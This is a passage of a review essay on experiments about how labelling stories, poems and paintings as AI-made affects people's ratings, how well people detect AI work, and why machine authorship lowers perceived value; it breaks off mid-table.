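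The last experiment tested whether readers were marking down ChatGPT's prose because it was bad. Each of 1,572 people was shown one of five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Crediting the story to AI lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting it to a person using AI lowered it by 0.390.

That second figure is hard to reconcile with the polls, in which people were much happier with AI that assists artists than with AI that replaces them. It also differs from the Columbia team's sixth experiment, where participants valued a painting by an artist "collaborating" with AI below human work but above work by AI alone. The wording may explain some of the difference. YouGov told people what the AI would do, such as translating subtitles. Readers who learn only that someone wrote a story "using an AI model" don't know whether the AI fixed the punctuation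 or wrote the ending, and they may assume it did much of the writing. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) supports this explanation. In its experiment, disclosing AI help lowered average quality ratings for essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated new content, and often made readers disagree more about the quality of the same piece.

### A short-fiction study without a clear penalty

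Todasco and Cesare (2026) used a similar design in *Know Your Author* but got a different result. They had Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown without an author line. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed responses from 254 of them.

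On an index combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant. Todasco and Cesare had predicted that the unlabelled stories would come in the middle, and instead they came last, which is awkward for the idea that the AI label does the damage. (The unlabelled version also lacked any author line, so it differed in more than one way.)

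The label did change how much time people thought had gone into the story. Participants estimated that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6, compared with 75 minutes when the story had no label. These are geometric averages, which limit the effect of a few very large guesses. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who thought Claude had written it. So participants noticed the label and inferred a large difference in effort from it, but their average ratings barely differed.

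Averages can also obscure differences between people. When Claude was the author, participants who were positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the story than those who were negative about it. Attitudes made less difference when the author was J. Taylor. The Columbia team, in contrast, found that the AI label lowered ratings whatever people thought of AI. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who knew AI tools well and people who did not, but people can know these tools well and still strongly dislike them, as many illustrators do with Midjourney.

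### Is it an exception?

The sample size alone could account for the result. There were 77 people in the human-label group and 83 in the AI-label group. The averages and spreads that Todasco and Cesare report give an effect size of about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the 0.24 from the 16 writing experiments. If the true effect were 0.24, a comparison of two groups this small would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take around 270 people per group. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could not reliably detect small effects, and they do not rule out a small penalty.

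Following their registered plan, Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 people who could not correctly recall the author label, which may have biased the comparison. Among those who read one of the stories under J. Taylor's name, 27% failed the recall question, compared with 12% elsewhere. Removing people after they have read the label can undo some of the balance that random assignment created. For instance, if some of those excluded had decided that the J. Taylor story was AI-made, the remaining readers would be unusually trusting. With so few people, it is hard to say how much this matters.

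An earlier experiment in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found that crediting ChatGPT made no significant difference to a story's ratings for quality, creativity or enjoyment. The 1,383 participants read a ChatGPT story of 500 to 600 words about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the *Mona Lisa*. Half the stories were fiction and half were factual. With nearly 700 people per group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.24, so sample size can't explain the null result. The same team then tested poems on 1,342 people and found small penalties, between 0.14 and 0.18. They later left the story experiment out of their average of 16 experiments because it included factual writing, and say that including it hardly changes the result.

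Perhaps the medium matters, and people mind AI less in prose than in poems or paintings. That was a reasonable guess in early 2023, but the team's later experiments found penalties for prose too, including the prize-winning stories. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, also found one using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in many different styles. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human writing, equivalent to an effect size of 0.28. (AI models doing the same judging showed a bias of 34.3 points, which is worth knowing for anyone planning to have an AI judge a writing contest with the labels left on.)

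Short length is not a convincing explanation either. A 200-word story may give readers too little time to care who wrote it, but in early 2023 the AI label lowered ratings of the poems, which are also short, and not of the longer stories. None of these studies varied the length of the same story, which would be the proper test.

That leaves the possibility that attitudes have changed. ChatGPT was a few months old when the first story experiment found no penalty, and Raj and colleagues suggest that its novelty may have softened early reactions. The penalty then persisted through their final experiment in June 2024. Todasco and Cesare used stories written in May 2025, so their weaker result could mean that readers have since got used to AI writing. But one small study cannot establish a trend, and Haverals' result from the same year suggests the opposite. Testing this would require repeating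 an old experiment with the same texts, labels and questions. The prize-winning stories would be a good choice because their quality does not change with each new AI model.

For now, the 16 writing experiments deserve more weight than the one by Todasco and Cesare because they involved about a hundred times as many people. However, Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that their participants came from an online platform whose members tend to be fairly tech-savvy, and that reactions to music or pictures could differ.

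### Guessing what the researchers want

The artificial setting of a label experiment could produce some of the penalty. If participants guess that the researchers expect the AI label to lower ratings, some may give lower ratings to comply. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics, a term that *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces to a 1962 paper by Orne. For a guess to distort the results, participants must be aware of the hypothesis, want to go along with it, and have some idea how to answer accordingly. A participant may well know that a study is about AI without knowing which result the researchers expect.

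In 2019, Mummolo and Peterson reported the most direct test of whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. In experiments with over 12,000 people, they told some participants the hypothesis, and this did not change the size of the effects. The experiments were not about art, but they suggest that people answering online surveys are less eager to please than critics assume.

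Other results also count against the objection. The penalty still appeared in the 16 writing experiments, where each reader saw one text with one label, which reveals much less about the study's purpose than 28 pictures with alternating labels. The Columbia finding about the second painting would be even harder to produce by guessing, because both groups saw a human label on that painting and would have had to work out that the researchers were interested in the label on the one before it. Todasco and Cesare's participants had an obvious cue that the study was about AI, but they did not mark the AI-labelled stories down by much. *Beauty Is Human* also cites differences in brain responses, which are difficult to adjust on purpose.

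None of this deals with participants who mark a picture down in protest. A person who is angry about AI might give it two out of seven while privately thinking it rather good, and would lose nothing by doing so. That person is not trying to please the researchers, so telling people the hypothesis, as Mummolo and Peterson did, would not expose the problem.

If participants don't believe the labels, as some don't, the error runs in the other direction and the measured effect is too small. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) used only AI-made images but told participants that people had made some of them, and they say they cannot be certain the deception worked. If a fifth of participants disbelieved and ignored the label, a measured effect of 0.24 would mean an effect of about 0.30 among the rest. Researchers could check for this by asking participants at the end who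 they think really made the work. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues also worry that asking about profundity or worth makes people judge a picture in a way they normally wouldn't.

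## What do people assume about authorship when there is no label?

Most pictures, songs and posts reach people without a reliable statement of who made them. People then rely on perceived authorship, their own belief about whether a person or a machine made the work. That belief is often wrong and is closely tied to how much they like the work.

### How well can people tell?

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human content. The studies yielded 34 estimates of accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Only eight were reliably above that: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. The extremes were 28%, for university instructors trying to spot machine translations, and 100%, for two expert poets who both identified an AI-written poem. (If each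 poet had a fifty-fifty choice, two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time.)

Some of the small studies with results "not reliably above chance" may have missed a modest ability to identify authorship. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of people in a study, regardless of how many items each person judged. By that method, a study with 20 people would need a score above about 72% to beat chance. Still, most of the scores were too low for anyone to rely on such judgments.

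People guess who wrote a text from cues that are often unreliable. Jakesch (2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people could not detect AI-written self-descriptions for professional, hospitality and dating sites. They associated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human writers. A language model can easily produce all three, so its user can make AI-written text seem more human than text written by people.

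Warnings and training may help people detect AI. In a small study that Ramos includes, people identified their chat partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be an AI, and 52% if they didn't. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment in which three kinds of training all made people better at spotting synthetic faces.

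### Fifty pictures on a blog

In autumn 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers of *Astral Codex Ten* to sort 50 pictures into human-made and AI-made. AI had made 26 of them. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60%, according to Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024). Alexander deliberately made the test hard by excluding AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoiding DALL-E's recognisable house style, so people would probably do better with the AI images they ordinarily see.

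Many respondents judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. Most thought each of the AI-made Impressionist pictures was human work, and most thought the only human one, a Gauguin, was made by AI. Sixty percent thought AI had made Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish to an English reader.

The average score was 60.6%, but professional artists averaged 66%, and those who hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right. Someone with a 60.6% chance on each picture would do that about once in two billion attempts, so those five had either real skill or prior knowledge of the answers. A digital artist who tried an early version of the test dismissed the AI-made *Ancient Gate*, one of Alexander's favourites, as "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent".

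After judging the pictures, respondents named their favourite. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the 9,152 people who had also judged who made their favourite. These respondents called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

That gap could be misleading if the people who chose certain pictures also call nearly everything human-made. The researchers therefore used a model that adds together how often a person says "human" in general, how human a picture looks to everyone, and a bonus if the picture is that person's favourite. The bonus averages 22.1 percentage points across respondents. For example, suppose someone says "human" only 45% of the time, 7 points below the average of about 52%. If 60% of people call a picture human-made, the model predicts a 53% chance that this person will too. If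 the picture is also their favourite, the prediction rises to about 75%.

The estimate was positive for all 50 pictures, and almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). Even for the AI-made picture *Ancient Gate*, 22% of the people who liked it best thought a human had made it, compared with 9% of other respondents. Liking a picture therefore doesn't help people tell who made it. Respondents were about 21 points more accurate on human-made favourites than on other human-made pictures, but about 21 points less accurate on AI-made favourites than on other AI-made pictures.

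### What critics of AI art liked

Respondents also gave their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from one to five. The two ends of that scale differed in what they chose and in what they believed about it:

| | Most negative about AI art | Most positive about AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed their favourite was human-made | 88% | 64% |
| If the favourite was AI-made, believed it was human-made | 80% | 56% |
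| Correct answers on all pictures | 63.9% | 60.3% |

Critics of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite slightly less often than the 52% expected if they had chosen at random. Alexander's conclusion that many people who thought they hated AI art actually preferred it therefore goes too far for the group as a whole. Critics were also the most accurate of the five opinion groups, so their dislike seems to depend slightly on something in the pictures.

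Still, 37% of the harshest critics named an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it. This was partly because they chose AI pictures that look human-made to most people. Other respondents called those pictures human-made 54% of the time, compared with 38% for enthusiasts' AI-made favourites. The critics were also about 9 percentage points more likely than enthusiasts to credit the same AI-made favourite to a person.

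A critic of AI art who credits the best AI pictures to people will mostly recognize the bad ones as AI. A low opinion of AI art could therefore persist even if the tools improved a great deal. The test can't confirm this, because participants gave their opinions only once, after they had seen the pictures.

The respondents were readers of one blog who volunteered for an AI test, so they don't represent the public. About two in five had a positive opinion of AI art, and the group was probably more interested in AI than most people. The percentages in the table could be quite different in a probability sample. The link between liking and perceived authorship has stronger support, because laboratory studies have found it with images, music and poems. Grassini and Koivisto, in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found that people liked AI-made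 images more than human-made ones, although the same people gave lower ratings to the images they believed were AI-made.

### Poems with and without a label

Porter and Machery (2024) report two experiments in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In the first, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. They identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

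In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, and another read that AI had written them all. A third group of 230 people got no information and guessed who had written each poem after rating it. These are the gaps on the question of how good the poem was, on a seven-point scale:

| Comparison | Who rated the poems | Difference in rating |
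|---|---|---|
| Human label minus AI label | Labelled groups | +0.81 |
| Guessed human minus guessed AI | Unlabelled group | +0.89 |
| Really human minus really AI | Unlabelled group | −1.12 |

So readers marked poems down when they thought AI had written them, whether they got that idea from a label or formed it themselves, and yet they preferred the poems that AI had in fact written. (The label effect is larger than in most of the writing experiments described earlier, but here the human label also carried a poet's name, and some of those names were as famous as Shakespeare's.)

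Porter and Machery think the AI poems did better because they were easier to understand. In the first experiment, readers explaining their guesses used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the human poems and 29 times about the AI ones. Nine in ten of these readers read poetry a few times a year at most. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems more bluntly in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two views are compatible, since a banal poem about sadness is easier to enjoy on one reading than T. S. Eliot's satire of a Boston newspaper.

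In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates read poems by established poets and by an AI persona called Naomi Efron. They judged the poets' work to be human-written 54% of the time and Efron's 52% of the time.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also reanalysed Porter and Machery's unlabelled group. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the probability that they guessed a human had written it was 11.5 percentage points higher, again holding the reader and the poem fixed. The increase was nearly the same for AI-written poems (11.7) and human-written ones (11.4).

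### Why liking and perceived authorship go together

One explanation is that people enjoy a work more because they think a person made it. Label experiments show that beliefs can have this effect, and in the poetry experiment the gap associated with people's guesses was about as large as the gap caused by labels. If this explanation is right, the link between liking a work and thinking it human should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship. The favourite bonus in the picture test was larger among the harshest critics of AI art (24.8 points) than among the keenest enthusiasts (16.6). But the enthusiasts' bonus was still about two thirds the size of the critics', and it is less obvious why they would enjoy a picture more for thinking it human.

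Porter and Machery prefer the opposite explanation. Readers expect to enjoy human poems more than AI poems, so they take their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a human wrote it. Some people explicitly reason this way. When respondents to the picture test explained their answer by praising a work's beauty or soul, they had judged it human-made 80% of the time, compared with 22% when they called it something like "generic" or "soulless". But few respondents gave reasons like these. The link between liking a work and judging it human-made was also about as strong among people who said they mainly looked for mistakes such as extra fingers (23.4 points) as among people who said they judged good or creative art to be human (23.8).

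Something else about a work might also raise both judgements. A viewer who recognises a famous painting, for example, may love it and know that a person painted it. Recognition can't be the main cause in the picture test, because the bonus was just as large (22.6 points) among the 4,704 people who had never seen any of the pictures before, and it can't explain the result for AI-made favourites. A taste for a whole style also explains little of the bonus, since 19 to 20 points remained when Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to judge alike. They can't rule out a more personal reaction to one picture, such as sensing an intention behind it, which could lead a viewer both to like it and to credit it to a person.

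People may also want to give answers that fit together, and feel awkward choosing a favourite that they have already called AI-made. The order of the questions doesn't settle this, because a wish to be consistent would affect whichever answer came second. The link appeared both when readers rated the poems before guessing the author and when respondents to the picture test judged authorship before naming a favourite. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues randomised the order for 65 people and found no difference.

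Separating the remaining explanations would take a new experiment, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest one. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with life, unless someone first points out what caused the mood. Researchers could similarly give viewers an unrelated source of pleasure, such as music, and remind half of them about it. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence that a human made the work, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoyment and that belief. If the belief causes the enjoyment instead, the reminder should make little difference.

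### When people know that some of it is AI

Perceived authorship can also affect trust in the person behind the work. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. Real hosts had written all the profiles, but the team told some participants that an AI system had generated them.

Participants who believed that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts as much as those who believed that the hosts had written their own, with both groups averaging 66.6 out of 100. Trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture. In the second experiment, participants didn't know which profiles AI had written, and the more strongly they suspected that a profile was AI-written, the less they trusted its host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial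 humans in *Blade Runner*.

In a third experiment, the team tested whether people were wary because they didn't know who had written what. They chose some profiles that people tended to think AI had written and others that seemed human. A control group believed hosts had written them all, and three other groups believed AI had written some. With no labels, the AI-like profiles lost 3.1 points relative to the human-like ones, compared with the control group. With labels, which removed the uncertainty, they lost 4.4. When participants had to rate how likely it was that AI had written each profile, the loss was 5.0 points. Uncertainty therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. Jakesch and colleagues think a mixture makes people pay attention to the source and treat it as a clue about the host. One participant called such profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

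The labelled group's averages show that only about half of the 4.4 points came from lower trust in the AI-labelled hosts. The rest came from higher trust in the other hosts, just as the Columbia paintings looked better when they followed an AI-labelled one. With 208 people split across four groups, neither shift is certain on its own.

These experiments studied hosts, not artists, and took place before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that researchers have since found the effect in chats, online dating and email. Using AI did not hurt the hosts when everyone used it and everyone knew, but that condition hardly exists for art. Most places where people find pictures, music or books now contain a mixture of human and AI work.

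### Accusations in book reviews

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 Amazon reviews with one to three stars for 78 bestsellers and used a language model to find accusations that AI wrote the book. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, though two were ordinary complaints. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, where all 13 accusations were about three titles, and below 6% in each of the seven other categories. Because the sample includes only low ratings, it doesn't show how often satisfied readers suspect AI. They would have less reason to suspect it if enjoyment counts as evidence of a human author.

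Some accusers had good evidence. Reviewers of gardening books pointed to photos of the wrong plants, authors who didn't seem to exist, and a colouring-book figure with leaves growing out of its head. Others gave no evidence, and two of them accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" seems to be becoming a general insult for formulaic writing.

Reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow were more likely to also accuse it of AI authorship if it was about AI (13.0%) than if it was about history, self-help or gardening (4.4%). These percentages represent only about 16 and 6 reviews, so the ratio is rough. Books about AI may also contain more AI-written text, which Dibia could not reliably check. Self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers, possibly because more of them were AI-written.

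Readers disagree about what AI writing looks like. Some of the Amazon reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of it. Dibia contrasts them with frequent users of language models, who in another study identified AI-written articles with high accuracy and treated flawless grammar as the giveaway.

Dibia found no sign that the accusations hurt a book's bestseller rank. The median rank was 5.5 for accused books and 7.0 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had 4.1 stars overall even though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of being written by AI. But every book in the sample had already reached a bestseller list, so the sample would not include any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

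## Why does machine authorship make a work seem worth less?

People think less of a work when they believe that AI made it, whether they got the belief from a label or from their own guess. Psychologists offer four main explanations. The work may seem to have taken little effort, or to have no real connection to a maker. People may treat art as communication and think that a machine has nothing to communicate. Or they may want creativity to remain exclusively human. (Moral objections to training data could also lower ratings, but they would apply just as much to a machine that worked hard and had feelings.)

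One series of experiments bears on every explanation except authenticity. For *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran two pilot studies, followed by five main experiments with 427 Chinese university students who had no professional art training. In the pilots, they produced paintings with AI tools, 30 people helped select the best material, and another 62 rated the paintings without labels. In the first main experiment, 60 students rated 80 of the paintings, half labelled as AI work and half credited to invented human painters. The students rated the human-labelled half higher for creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking. Each painting kept the same label throughout, but a difference in quality between the halves is unlikely to explain the result, because they scored almost the same without labels in the pilot ratings (6.02 and 6.08 for creativity).

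The team reports effect sizes between 0.63 and 0.92, far above the 0.24 from the 16 writing experiments. Some of the difference may come from how the effect sizes were calculated. The reported figures match a formula for comparing two separate groups, but the same students rated both halves. If each student's average ratings for the two halves were correlated at 0.7, the standardised effect sizes would be about 0.34 to 0.50.

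Students with a better opinion of AI also showed a smaller label effect. This helps predict who will mark AI work down, but it doesn't explain why.

### Effort

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a work better the more effort it seems to have taken. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt described it in 2004 after three experiments, in which they varied how much effort seemed to have gone into a poem, some paintings, and medieval arms and armour. The habit is often sensible, because quality can be hard to judge directly and a painting or book that took longer to make is usually better, as the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out.

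In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how labels affected 618 users of short online videos. Those who saw an AI label thought the creator had put in less effort than those who saw no label. A "human-made" label made no difference, presumably because viewers already assumed that a person had made the video.

If low effort explains the penalty, the penalty should shrink when people think the machine put in more effort. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues told 60 students about SuperPainter, a fictional AI model that had supposedly taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. The students then rated 78 paintings credited to human artists, SuperPainter or ordinary AI. They thought the humans had put in the most effort and the ordinary AI the least. Ratings for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy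 followed the same order, but the students didn't like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than the ordinary AI's.

However, the students also read that SuperPainter was an enhanced model unlike others on the market, so they may have expected a better product. It is also unclear whether the effort they had in mind was the engineers' four years of work or the software's half-hour run. A cleaner test would describe the same model as taking either ten seconds or 40 minutes. *Humans versus AI* describes a different approach by Chamberlain and colleagues (2018), who found that people were less biased against computer art after watching videos of robots physically making it. But a robot with a brush looks more like an artist as well as more hard-working, so effort may not explain the change.

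*Humans versus AI* also measured several possible explanations together. In its second experiment, 148 people viewed 30 paintings with randomly assigned labels and rated how much they liked each one and how much emotion, story, personal meaning and effort they found in it. The AI label lowered all of these ratings, including liking, which fell by 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

The team then fitted an equation that predicts liking from the label and the other ratings. Each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.11 points more liking under an AI label and 0.23 points more under a human label. For two paintings with the same ratings on everything else, the human label's advantage in liking is

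−0.28 + (0.12 × effort) − (0.09 × story).

If both paintings score three out of five for effort and story, this comes to −0.19, so people like the one with the AI label slightly more. The penalty appears only because people usually see less effort and story in AI-labelled paintings.

That fits the idea that a label lowers liking by changing what people see in a painting. But someone who dislikes a painting because of its label may also mark it down for effort, story and emotion out of general irritation. Adjusting for those ratings would then hide the dislike without explaining it. A simple effort heuristic also doesn't easily explain the equation, because effort counts for about twice as much when people think a person made the painting.

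The effort heuristic is well known, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ziano and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the original experiments. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the result for paintings held up, but the result for the poem failed to replicate in one attempt and was mixed in another. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people infer from effort depends on whether they have been thinking that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Arielli points out that audiences have often taken a skilled artist's apparent effortlessness as a sign of genius, yet few people seem to judge an image generator that way.

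A large difference in perceived effort does not always produce a large penalty. Readers in Todasco and Cesare's study thought the human writer had spent far longer on the story than Claude, but they gave the two versions similar ratings.

### Authenticity

A perfect copy of a painting is worth much less than the original, even if the copyist worked harder. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments to find out why. They described imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an object, and varied the kind of object (such as a painting or a piece of furniture) and how the original and the duplicate came about.

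The results supported two reasons for valuing originals over copies. People value an original as a unique creative act, which Newman and Bloom call a performance, and a copyist doesn't perform the same act. People also care about the object's physical contact with the artist. Psychologists call this contagion, the belief that an object takes on something of a person who has touched it. As an example, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, cite other research finding that buyers pay less for an object handled by an admired person if it has since been sterilised.

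An AI-made picture lacks both a human performance and a human touch. If this is why people value it less, the penalty should remain even when the human and AI works take equal effort. Contagion is hard to apply to digital art, though, because human digital art often lacks physical contact too. Most label experiments show pictures or text on a screen, where no artist has touched anything the participant sees. Participants who mark down only the AI-labelled version must care about a less literal connection. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes another study by Newman and colleagues, in which one participant, commenting on a duplicate, said the artist had "poured his heart and soul into" the original, something an illustrator can also do on a tablet.

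Researchers often use mediation analysis to estimate the part of the AI penalty linked to authenticity. They ask participants how authentic a work seems, then calculate how much of the AI label's effect on liking those ratings could explain. Suppose an AI label lowers perceived authenticity by one point, and each point of authenticity is associated with 0.2 points of liking. Researchers would then attribute 0.2 points of the penalty to authenticity. Carson and colleagues cite experiments by Raj and colleagues and by Kirk and Givi in which perceived inauthenticity and moral disgust statistically accounted for some of the penalty.

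Such results are weaker than they look because the researchers randomly assign only the label, not how authentic readers find the work. Authenticity is also close in meaning to what it is supposed to explain, so a reader who calls an AI-labelled poem inauthentic may just be restating the label.

People who use AI for creative work report a similar loss of connection. Carson and colleagues recruited 651 British and American adults who used AI at least twice a week, and asked them to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the first of three studies, participants said they had felt more authentic while making the work alone (6.14 out of 7, compared with 4.95) and identified with it more (5.77 compared with 4.45). They felt guiltier about the AI-assisted work (2.16 compared with 1.48), but not very guilty about either.

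The second study, which the team preregistered, tested several explanations against each other. Its 250 participants also rated how much love and effort each work contained, and how good, unique and expensive it was. The gap in authenticity was 1.25 points:

| Route from AI use to lower authenticity | Points |
|---|---|
| Less love in the work | 0.51 |
| Less effort | 0.16 |
| Lower quality | 0.05 |
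| Less uniqueness or lower price | No reliable contribution |
| Not explained by any of these | 0.50 |

Love was therefore a better explanation than effort, as it had been in earlier research on why shoppers prefer handmade goods. But in the third study, Carson and colleagues tried to change how much love people felt and failed. They asked some participants to think about the parts of their own work they had felt passionate about, and others about the parts they had not. The two groups gave similar ratings for love (5.97 and 5.64) and for authenticity. The team suggests that love for one's own work may be hard to change. Another possibility is that love and authenticity are two names for much the same feeling, in which case one can't explain the other.

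Participants also chose which works to recall. In the second study, 59 of the works made alone were craft, hobby or DIY projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted works. Someone might love a quilt more than an AI-assisted logo for reasons that have little to do with AI. Even if makers put less of themselves into AI-assisted work, audiences may not be able to tell.

### Mind

On another view, people value art because it tells them something about what another person felt, noticed or meant. In the theoretical paper *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that viewers try to reconstruct how a human mind got from an intention to the finished work. They can admire the surface of AI art, but the reconstruction fails. Dolese expects viewers to then feel anger that a rule about who should author art has been broken, and unease at a machine that seems to do something uniquely human.

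Research on how people perceive minds usually separates experience, the capacity to feel, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. *Beauty Is Human* cites work showing that people attribute more of both to humans than to machines. If this difference explains the penalty, the penalty should be largest where expression matters most and small or absent for useful objects. The label effects in visual art partly fit this prediction, since in de Rooij's meta-analysis the AI label lowered judgements of meaning more than judgements of beauty or colour.

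*The Mind in the Object* comes closest to testing this directly. Its studies varied the type of object, whether it was made by hand or machine and by analogue or digital means, and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. The proposed mechanism, that people value an object as human expression in material form, held for symbolic objects but not for functional or aesthetic ones. Uniqueness, scarcity, physical touch and creative performance could not explain the results. This challenges Newman and Bloom's two explanations, performance and touch.

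The fifth experiment by Zhang and colleagues also fits. They asked 102 students to rate the novelty and usefulness of 60 suggested uses for various materials, such as preserving flowers in transparent resin. Some students saw no labels, while others read that AI had suggested half the uses and earlier participants the other half. The labels made no significant difference. The usefulness ratings were about five times as likely if the labels had no effect as if they had one, but the novelty ratings were less than twice as likely, which is weak evidence. The missing penalty probably isn't explained by crediting the human ideas to ordinary people, because Raj and colleagues found a penalty even though they credited most of their human texts to earlier participants. But one-line suggestions differ from paintings in many ways besides how much feeling people expect in them, and those differences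 could also explain the result.

In their fourth experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked some of 85 students to think about the story and feelings in each painting, and others to concentrate on technique. The instructions made no difference to where the students said they directed their attention, but the labels did. Students reported paying more attention to emotion in paintings labelled as human-made, and feeling more positive about them. An unplanned analysis suggested that this extra attention led to higher ratings, but the students might also have looked for emotion in the paintings because they already liked them.

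Two results from Raj and colleagues count against the mind explanation. The penalty was no smaller after readers had seen an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, or when the label credited a person using AI, which put a human mind behind the story. But the article may not have convinced readers that AI has feelings, and readers may have assumed the person contributed little. To test the first possibility, researchers would need to measure how much experience and agency each reader attributes to AI, and see whether changing those beliefs changes the penalty.

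### Human uniqueness

The remaining explanation is that people regard creativity as part of what makes humans special, so admiring a machine's painting means conceding that humans are less special. If so, the penalty should come mostly from people who hold that belief, and it should grow when AI seems threatening.

In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues tested the first prediction with four experiments, which Hedrih (2023) describes in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. In each, participants saw or heard two works, read that a human had made one and AI the other, and said which inspired more awe. In reality, either humans had made both works or AI had. The first experiment used AI-made music with 206 Dutch students, and the second used human-made paintings with 298 British residents. Both groups felt less awe for the work labeled as AI-made.

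In the third experiment, 404 British residents compared two paintings by AICAN, an AI system, and answered five questions about whether creativity is uniquely human. Only people who scored high on this belief showed the penalty for AI-labeled work. In the fourth, with 800 British residents, the penalty was larger among those who held the belief more strongly. Participants were also less willing to buy the poster with the AI label. They found it less creative, which accounted for their reduced awe.

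Some of this result is close to circular. If someone says that only humans can be creative, their lower creativity rating for an AI-labelled poster adds little information. The effect on awe is more informative. But Millet and colleagues measured the belief rather than assigning it, so something else about the people who hold it could explain the effect. For instance, they might think that creativity requires feelings, in which case the mind explanation would predict the same pattern.

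The third experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested the role of threat. They told 120 students that an illustration company was considering an AI model. Half read that it would assist the company's artists, and the other half read that it would replace many of them if it performed well. The students then compared 40 pairs of paintings, with one painting in each pair credited to employees and the other to AI. Both groups preferred the paintings credited to employees more often, but this preference was much stronger in the group that had read about replacement, with an effect size of 1.26.

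Such a large effect may have a simpler cause. The students believed they were evaluating the model for the company and that voting for its paintings would get the artists sacked, so some probably voted to protect the artists' jobs. The team could have avoided this by telling students about artists being replaced at a different company, or that their ratings would not affect anyone's job.

In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese students rated poems and oil paintings as less creative when they were labelled as AI-made, whether a person or AI had made them. The difference between labels was smaller among students with more exposure to AI and among those studying science or technology. These students may feel less threatened by AI, or may like it more.

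### Which explanations compete?

Most of these explanations are compatible. According to Dolese, effort and contagion matter because they are evidence of a human mind at work, which would also explain why effort mattered more in *Humans versus AI* when a work was labeled as human-made. Similarly, some people may think creativity is uniquely human because they believe only humans have feelings.

They do disagree about some cases, however:

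| Case | Effort | Authenticity | Mind | Human uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spends a month on a picture and not a minute | Penalty shrinks | Penalty stays | Penalty stays | Penalty stays |
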